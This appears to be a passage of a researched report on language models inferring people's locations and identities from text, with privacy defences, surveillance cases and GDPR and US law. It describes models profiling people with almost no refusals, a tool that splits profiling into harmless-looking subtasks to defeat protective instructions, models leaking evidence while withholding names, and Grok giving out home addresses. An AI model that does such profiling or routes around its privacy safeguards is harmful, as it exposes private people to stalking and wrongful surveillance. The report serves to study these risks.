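|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 26 of 53 | 40 | 27 | 96% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 24 | 33 | 23 | 97% |
| Guided rewriting of eight standard facts | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66% |
| New method, with an open-weight model | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76% |
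| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The detailed instruction gave worse protection than the short one, probably because it also told the model what to preserve. The new method improves on the older guided rewriting in both respects, which suggests that a fixed list of facts omits much of what identifies people. But the result of 7 out of 53 comes from a small sample, so the true rate for that attacker could plausibly be from about 7% to 25%. The agents in this test also had no special strategy for rewritten text.

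Wen and Li replaced facts about the speaker with plausible false ones in 143 of their invented interviews, and the average accuracy of twelve attackers fell from 75% to 34%. Several of the reasoning models detected the contradictions and discounted them as transcription errors. False details can also lead an attacker to the wrong person, so a false home location could send a harasser to a stranger's door.

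### Which requests models refuse

In 2023, the most cautious provider's models declined about a tenth of the profiling requests in the Reddit experiment. More recent tests don't suggest that refusals have become more common. Li and colleagues observed none in their main test of 2,862 attempts to identify an interviewee. In Wen and Li's sample, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting correctly named 95% of the speakers when asked directly, so it can't have declined many of the requests.

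In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to profile people, starting from little more than a name and an employer or university. With web search on, most models refused none of the requests. In a further test with 30 volunteers, a profiling tool based on GPT-4.1 ran without any refusals and collected an average of 68 details about each person. The volunteers confirmed that 92% of these details were correct.

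These tests used the models through researchers' own software, and the companies' consumer apps may have additional filters. Most of the tests asked for a name or a full profile. A request to guess someone's city sounds more innocent, so models probably don't decline it more often.

Models behave differently when an operator adds a privacy instruction ahead of the user's request. Wen and Li's instruction not to identify people had these effects:

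| Model | Correct names without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 95% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% |

A model can score 0% and still have found the person's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved the name in 62% of cases, and when it withheld the name, it nearly always described the evidence. A reader could use that description to finish the search. GPT-5.6 Terra retrieved the name in only 18% of cases and returned an empty answer, which protects the person much better.

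Chen and colleagues also tried a protective instruction, but it had almost no effect on any of their four models. Their tool splits profiling into small jobs, such as rating a web page's relevance or extracting facts from it, none of which looks like an attempt to expose anyone. The models were also older than Wen and Li's. Ko and colleagues found a related problem in ordinary analysis, where Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases without being asked to identify anyone. A privacy instruction could suppress this, but it also made the models worse at their assigned task.

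Providers have difficulty refusing harmful requests because these can be identical to useful ones. Suppose a message says that the water has reached the clinic steps and the footbridge by the market is gone. A relief worker who asks a model where the writer is may be trying to send a boat, but a violent former partner could ask the same question about the same message, and the model cannot check who is asking. Masis and O'Connor chose open-weight models for their work on location descriptions partly to avoid sending sensitive text to outside servers. A stalker can also use these models to avoid a provider's safeguards.

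A model could still refuse selectively. Mapping which districts a hundred messages come from is useful to a relief agency and reveals little about any one writer, but locating a single named person to a specific street is much riskier. A provider could also watch for repeated questions about the same private individual. Such rules would sometimes hinder rescues, which often require a street-level location.

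### Who can act

Writers can change a post before anyone sees it, but they have little control over what others publish about them. In Chen and colleagues' volunteer study, 75% of participants found information published about them without their consent, and all of them felt unable to control it. Some got pages and copies removed after the team helped them send formal requests with evidence attached. Hiding instructions in a personal web page to confuse profiling tools blocked at most 0.23% of attempts.

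Platforms see a post when a warning would help most, and Wang and colleagues recommend building such warnings into the services people already use. But platforms may have an incentive not to warn users. Chen and colleagues reviewed the policies of ten large social platforms and found that half explicitly use people's published posts for inference by language models. They also found cases of AI search tools still displaying personal details after the original posts were gone. When they reported the problems, only one platform said it intended to act.

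Model providers can make misuse less convenient, but only on their own services. Two of the five most accurate set-ups in Wen and Li's full test used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these models without the developers' safeguards.

Organisations that publish interviews, chat logs or other personal texts are best placed to prevent harm, because they hold the whole collection before release and can attack it themselves. Li and colleagues advise them to test the collection against several models and tell participants about the remaining risk. Wen and Li decided not to release their interviews, even though the conversations are invented, but plan to let other researchers run tests under controlled access.

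A publisher can't take back a dataset when better models arrive. GPT-4.1 mini (released April 2025) named 27% of the people in Wen and Li's sample from masked text, and GPT-5.6 Terra (released July 2026) named 79% from the same text.

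## Reported surveillance uses and the law on inferred location

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that had been giving Claude social media posts in batches of about 25. The operator wanted each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for every answer. The task closely resembles the one in the Reddit experiment, except that the operator was building a commercial surveillance product.

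Most other reported cases of AI and location use different methods. A system can infer a place from what someone wrote, look up an address in a database, use phone location data bought from a broker, or recognise the setting of a photograph. News coverage often doesn't distinguish between these methods, but the accuracy figures for attribute inference apply only to inferring a place from text.

### Locations inferred from posts

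Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes the banned account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone working for it. The platform mapped users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region and sorted them into six groups, such as clerical, military and diaspora. It then produced briefings in formal Arabic in the style of government reports. Anthropic found the platform at the pilot stage, with no evidence that the vendor later used it against real targets.

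The published report does not state how precise the locations were or how many were correct. Sorting people into a "diaspora" group requires only the correct country. The operator had put invented accounts into its training material, so some of the posts may not have come from real people. The case therefore shows that a vendor tried to sell this kind of inference, but not that the product worked.

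Other operations in the same report involved location less directly. An operation aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to turn messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles of people connected with Uyghurs in Syria, and to locate Uyghur businesses there. Anthropic says Claude also helped locate individuals but doesn't explain how. The messages may have named the places outright. A group linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement sorted people inside Iran by city, age and arrest history.

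In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write the software for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The system includes watch lists tied to areas on a map. Its data comes from the mobile networks, and Claude did not infer anyone's location from their writing.

OpenAI has mostly reported plans for surveillance systems. According to its *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), one user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. The system would have compared transport bookings with police records, which doesn't require inferring anything from posts. Another user wanted a project plan for a tool to scan six social platforms for political and religious content, but did not run the monitoring on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting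 AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar request for a system to watch "key persons" online, to which ChatGPT gave only general advice on storing data.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports are good evidence that the events they describe happened, because the companies could read the requests, but poor evidence of how common such uses are. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases, and OpenAI calls its own a "limited snapshot". Neither company can count the users it failed to detect or those who run other models on their own computers. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that some operators moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them.

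Klein also told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases mostly support this, since they involved familiar targets such as dissidents, religious minorities and exiles. But lower costs can bring more people within those groups under surveillance. One Chinese religious affairs unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included private citizens as well as cardinals.

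### What American agencies have bought

In the United States, much of the evidence comes from procurement records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), bought two tools from Penlink in September 2025 for about $2 million. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) describes them separately, while other accounts tend to merge them. Webloc shows which phones were in an area at a given time and where else they have been. Tangles monitors social media accounts, matches faces and analyses the sentiment of posts.

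Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reports a further $5.7 million contract for software from Zignal Labs, another social media monitoring company. *Cops can creep on Airbnb* (Cole, 2026) describes Raven, a tool that matches a photograph of a room to a specific property. Police in Los Angeles and the sheriff's office in Miami-Dade have bought access to it.

| Tool | Main input | How it obtains a location |
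|---|---|---|
| Webloc | Phone location data | Bought |
| Tangles | Social media posts and images | No location inference from text reported |
| Zignal Labs | Social media posts | No location inference from text reported |
| ELITE | Government records | Looked up, then scored |
| Raven | Photographs | Matched to listings and other images |

ELITE, a tool that the data-analysis company Palantir made for ICE, comes closest to the methods described earlier. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) says that ELITE uses generative AI to extract addresses from rap sheets (records of arrests and convictions) and warrants, which are often hard to read. This is a form of toponym recognition, because the address is already in the document. According to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, the tool maps potential deportation targets and gives each person's address a "confidence score". The score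 draws on data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies to estimate whether a recorded address is current. Nothing in the guide's description suggests that the score comes from the person's own writing.

The official record of such tools is incomplete. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) notes that DHS's inspector general found 66 uses of AI that the department had at first left out of its mandatory reporting, so a tool's absence from the inventory is weak evidence that DHS does not use it. 404 Media also reports that the legal group Just Futures Law has sued for contracts, training material and correspondence between ICE and Palantir.

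ICE's plans for monitoring social media involve contractors as well as software licences. In December 2025, Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) described a request for contractors who could monitor platforms around the clock. A year later, YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reported that ICE had hired Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million, after asking contractors to watch nine platforms. YAC News is a little-known outlet, so its account needs confirmation from the contract.

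Contracts and requests for contractors show what an agency paid for or wanted. They don't show how employees use a tool or how often it is right. An analyst who already receives a stream of posts could easily ask a language model where the writers live, but a monitoring contract alone does not establish that anyone has done so.

### Chatbots that gave out home addresses

In December 2025, the news site Futurism tested whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, would disclose people's home addresses. Reporters entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures, often adding only the word "address". Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that ten replies gave the correct current home address, seven an old address and four a correct work address. In about a dozen cases Grok supplied details of other people, often with similar names, and it refused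 outright only once.

Grok was looking these addresses up. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), points out that Futurism's screenshots show at least some of them attributed to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. The people affected need not have posted anything, so rewriting their posts would not have protected them.

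Mireshghallah and Li (2025) make the same distinction in *Position*. They separate "indirect attribute inference", in which a model deduces a fact such as location from innocuous text, from "direct attribute aggregation", in which it searches for a fact that is already online. The two require different remedies. Removing an address from a broker's site can stop a lookup, but it doesn't prevent a model from inferring the location from a revealing post.

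The 30% success rate in Futurism's test is not an estimate for the public at large, because the test covered only 33 names and the reporters do not describe a random sample. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classifies the disclosures as an AI incident, but it relies on press coverage and does not independently confirm them. The test is still strong evidence that the disclosures were not an isolated error, because very simple requests produced them repeatedly.

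Other chatbots refused Futurism's direct requests. Sherman found that Gemini also refused, but when he asked where else he might find an address, it named several people-search sites. The user would still have to search those sites and might have to pay a small fee.

### When the location is wrong

In Futurism's test, about 19 of the 33 replies gave either an old address or another person's details. Someone who acted on one of those would probably have gone to the wrong person's home. If the visitor were violent, the person living there would be in danger despite having no connection to the dispute and no reason to expect it.

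In 2016, the journalist Kashmir Hill reported that the company MaxMind had linked more than 600 million internet addresses to a point beside a farmhouse in Kansas. MaxMind knew only that these addresses were in the United States, so it had assigned them a default point near the centre of the country. Users of its database read the coordinates as an exact location, and for years police officers, federal agents and angry strangers came to the farm looking for thieves, scammers and missing people.

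A confidence score helps only if the people who use it understand the remaining uncertainty. If officers visit 50 addresses that each have a score of 80%, and the scores are right on average, about ten visits will be to the wrong home. ELITE's error rate is not public. Biometric Update argues that relying on such scores raises questions about warrants and probable cause, the level of evidence that American police generally need for an arrest or a search. An address that is probably current may justify further checks, but a score alone does not establish who is at the address.

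Errors have different consequences in crisis response. If a model places a flood report in the wrong village, a rescue boat may arrive hours too late. But people who send such reports usually want to be found, and a relief team can compare several messages or call back. Cafferata and colleagues' advice to favour finding more places, even if that means more false alarms, makes sense for such a team but would be dangerous for compiling a list of homes to raid.

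### How the GDPR treats a deduced location

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The definition is not limited to measured information. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes the use of personal data to analyse or predict someone's "location or movements". In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. A guess that a particular person lives in Melbourne is therefore personal data, even if it is wrong.

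Pseudonymous authors are a harder case because the law applies only if someone can identify them. Under the regulation's introductory text, this depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. As identification becomes cheaper, companies will find it harder to argue that it is unlikely, so the law can cover more text.

Under the GDPR, public posts remain personal data. A company that infers locations from them needs a legal basis, usually a "legitimate interest" that the writers' rights do not outweigh. It must normally tell the writers what it is doing, unless that would take disproportionate effort. The GDPR relaxes its ban on processing especially sensitive data, such as religion or health, when people have "manifestly made public" the data themselves. This exception doesn't waive the other duties. It also fits inferred data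 poorly, because someone who complains online about a hook turn hasn't made public where they live.

A home area may reveal especially sensitive data, although it is not on the list of such data itself. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that information counts as sensitive if a person's sexual orientation can be deduced from it. By the same reasoning, a location inferred from posts could be sensitive if it showed that the writer regularly attended a particular mosque.

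The regulation also requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. This would help someone if a company had recorded the wrong address for them, but only if they knew about the entry. The people in Futurism's test would have had no way to know that a stranger had received their details.

The GDPR allows processing personal data to protect someone's vital interests, and its introductory text mentions humanitarian emergencies and natural disasters. An aid agency mapping calls for help therefore has a much stronger legal position than a company mapping political opponents, even if both use the same model.

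Some of the most serious cases fall partly or wholly outside the regulation:

- A person who uses a chatbot for purely personal purposes may be exempt, though the company that provides it is not. Posting the result for everyone to read would normally end the exemption. Stalking and harassment laws apply in either case.
- Police in the EU follow a separate directive. It requires them, as far as possible, to distinguish data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. A model's guess is not exactly a personal assessment, but the purpose of the rule clearly supports labelling it as a guess.
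- National security lies outside EU data protection law. In the United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) finds that the government exempts intelligence agencies from many rules on AI, and that they use it almost entirely in secret.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could identify them. The Commission presented this as a clarification based on a 2025 judgment, *EDPS v SRB*, in which the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case.

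The change would matter for datasets such as the interviews that Anthropic published. An organisation that had removed the names could argue that it could no longer identify anyone, even though a recipient with a search agent could. The argument would be weak if the organisation had such an agent itself, since the test would still consider the means available to it. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the new definition in a joint opinion in February 2026, arguing that it went beyond the court's judgment and would narrow the concept of personal data. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the change.

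### Precise geolocation in California and Virginia

American state laws often protect "precise geolocation" more strongly than ordinary personal data. California lets consumers limit how a business uses it, and Virginia requires a business to get consent before processing it. The definitions, in section 1798.140 of California's Civil Code and section 59.1-575 of the Code of Virginia, are similar but differ in ways that affect how they apply to text.

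| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Data "derived from a device" | Information "derived from technology", such as GPS coordinates |
| Link to a person | Used, or intended to be used, to locate a consumer | Directly identifies a person's specific location |
| Size | An area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet | Precise and accurate within a radius of 1,750 feet |
| Exclusions in the definition | None, but regulations may change it | Content of communications, and some utility meter data |

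In metric units, the radii are 564 and 533 metres, and the circles cover about 1.0 and 0.9 square kilometres. Most of the inferences in the experiments were far too coarse to qualify. Naming a writer's city is not nearly precise enough, and even a guess within 1 km of the right point can fall outside both circles.

California's test uses area and Virginia's uses distance, so an inferred street can meet the first but not the second. Suppose a model infers that someone lives on a road 3 km long, and the road and its houses form a strip 100 metres wide. The strip covers 0.3 square kilometres, which is small enough for California's test, but its ends are 1.5 km from the middle, which is too far for Virginia's.

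California's phrase "derived from a device" is more naturally read as covering signals that a device produces, such as GPS coordinates or the Wi-Fi networks around it, than a location guessed from text. Suppose a resident of Springfield complains online about a brass band that practises below their window, opposite the State St library, and a model works out the block. The model's conclusion comes from the meaning of the words and would be the same if the resident had written them on paper. The resident typed the post on a phone, so the location is in a loose sense "derived from a device", but so is almost everything online, and this reading would leave the phrase with hardly any effect.

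Virginia's phrase "derived from technology" is broader, and a language model is technology. However, the information must also "directly" identify the location, and a location inferred from mentions of a brass band and a library is indirect. The definition's only example is a form of measurement, which also suggests that inferences are not covered. The exclusion for the content of communications suggests the same, although a lawyer could reply that the post is content and the model's conclusion is new data. Virginia also requires accuracy, so a confident guess at the wrong house would not qualify. In California, data "intended to be used" to locate someone might qualify even if it were wrong.

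A location inferred from text is therefore probably not precise geolocation under California law, and the argument that it qualifies under Virginia law is only slightly stronger. A court could read either definition more broadly. But if any record of where someone lives qualified, every delivery address on an order form would be sensitive data, which neither legislature seems to have intended.

The inference may still be ordinary personal information. California's law expressly includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer. Virginia's definition does not mention inferences, but it covers information that is "linked or reasonably linkable" to an identifiable person, which is broad enough to include an inferred home.

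Both states exclude publicly available information, which covers government records and information that a business reasonably believes the consumer has lawfully made available to the general public. A business can therefore collect an open post without most of the duties that apply to personal information, though a post that the writer restricted to a specific audience does not count as public. It is less clear whether the exclusion extends to a conclusion drawn from an open post, such as the resident's unpublished address, inferred from a complaint about a band.

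California's attorney general concluded in a 2022 opinion that consumers' right to see the data companies hold about them covers inferences, even those a company drew from public information that it need not disclose. Courts do not have to follow the opinion, which was based on an earlier version of the law, but its reasoning fits inferred locations well.

Looked-up addresses can have less legal protection than inferred ones. A home address from a public property record falls outside both states' definitions of personal information. California's Delete Act lets residents send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, but it also exempts information from public records. These laws therefore protect a phone's coordinates the most and a home address from property tax records the least, although a stalker could use either.

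These laws also apply only to businesses of a certain size or type, so they do not bind ICE, the police or a person searching for a former partner. The main limit on government searches is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location history from its network. The government had argued that the records placed the suspect only within a wide area, so investigators had to infer where he was within it. The court replied that it had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search".

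That reasoning would support the argument that an inferred location deserves protection. But *Carpenter* concerned records that people create simply by carrying a phone, whereas they choose to publish public posts. The decision also did not settle what happens when an agency buys location data instead of demanding it. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans.

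### The dispute over public data

Police and security agencies have a strong argument for reading individual public posts. The Supreme Court wrote in 1967 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public". An officer who sees a public threat should not have to ignore it, and a rule that let everyone except the police read the post would be hard to defend. Agencies can also argue that speed matters and that a tool's output is only a lead. DHS says ELITE saves officers time and gives them better leads from records the government already holds. Surveillance technology has also helped solve serious crimes. ScheerPost (2026), which is critical of DHS's purchases, says investigators used the same type of location technology to identify people who attacked the US Capitol in 2021, and that police departments used it to target Black Lives Matter activists.

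Privacy groups reply that collecting and linking public facts creates something new. Sherman compares a paper record in a filing cabinet with the same record on a broker's website. Finding the paper record requires knowing roughly where a person lives and visiting a government office, while finding the online version takes little more than a name. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) raises a related objection to ELITE, warning against combining the government's information in a single searchable system. People who gave an address to get health insurance did not expect immigration officers to use it.

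The groups also worry about people who are never located. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) argues that agencies' monitoring of protesters, students and journalists discourages free expression. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) warns that tools that infer where photographs were taken have the same effect. Even an inaccurate tool can cause this harm, since people may stop posting because they believe it works. The harm is very difficult to measure, and the documented cases do not show how many people have changed what they write.

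The Supreme Court accepted a version of the filing-cabinet argument in 1989, when journalists asked the FBI for a man's rap sheet. Its contents were already in public records around the country, but the court ruled that the compiled sheet could remain private because the scattered records had "practical obscurity". Lermen and colleagues used the same phrase for the protection that language models remove. The ruling shows that American law can treat a compilation as more private than its parts. However, it concerned requests under the Freedom of Information Act and did not limit what police may do with rap sheets, which ELITE now reads.

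Researchers often point to a gap between the main risks and current protections. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with protecting users' chats from direct leaks. Leaks through AI agents, inference and the gathering of scattered public facts together accounted for less than 8%. Mireshghallah and Li's strongest argument is that a model that never leaks its training data can still infer where a stranger lives from text that a user pastes in. They recommend combining technical measures, such as keeping data on the user's device, with better tools for users and changes in policy.

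The agencies' argument is convincing when an officer reads one post, but much weaker when software combines thousands of posts to locate people nobody suspects of anything. The writers chose to publish each post, but most could not realistically have foreseen what the posts would reveal together. A rule based on the inferred location as well as its source would handle this better. It could treat a home located to a single block as sensitive whether the location came from a phone, a photograph or the text of a post, while still allowing a relief agency to map a flood by district.
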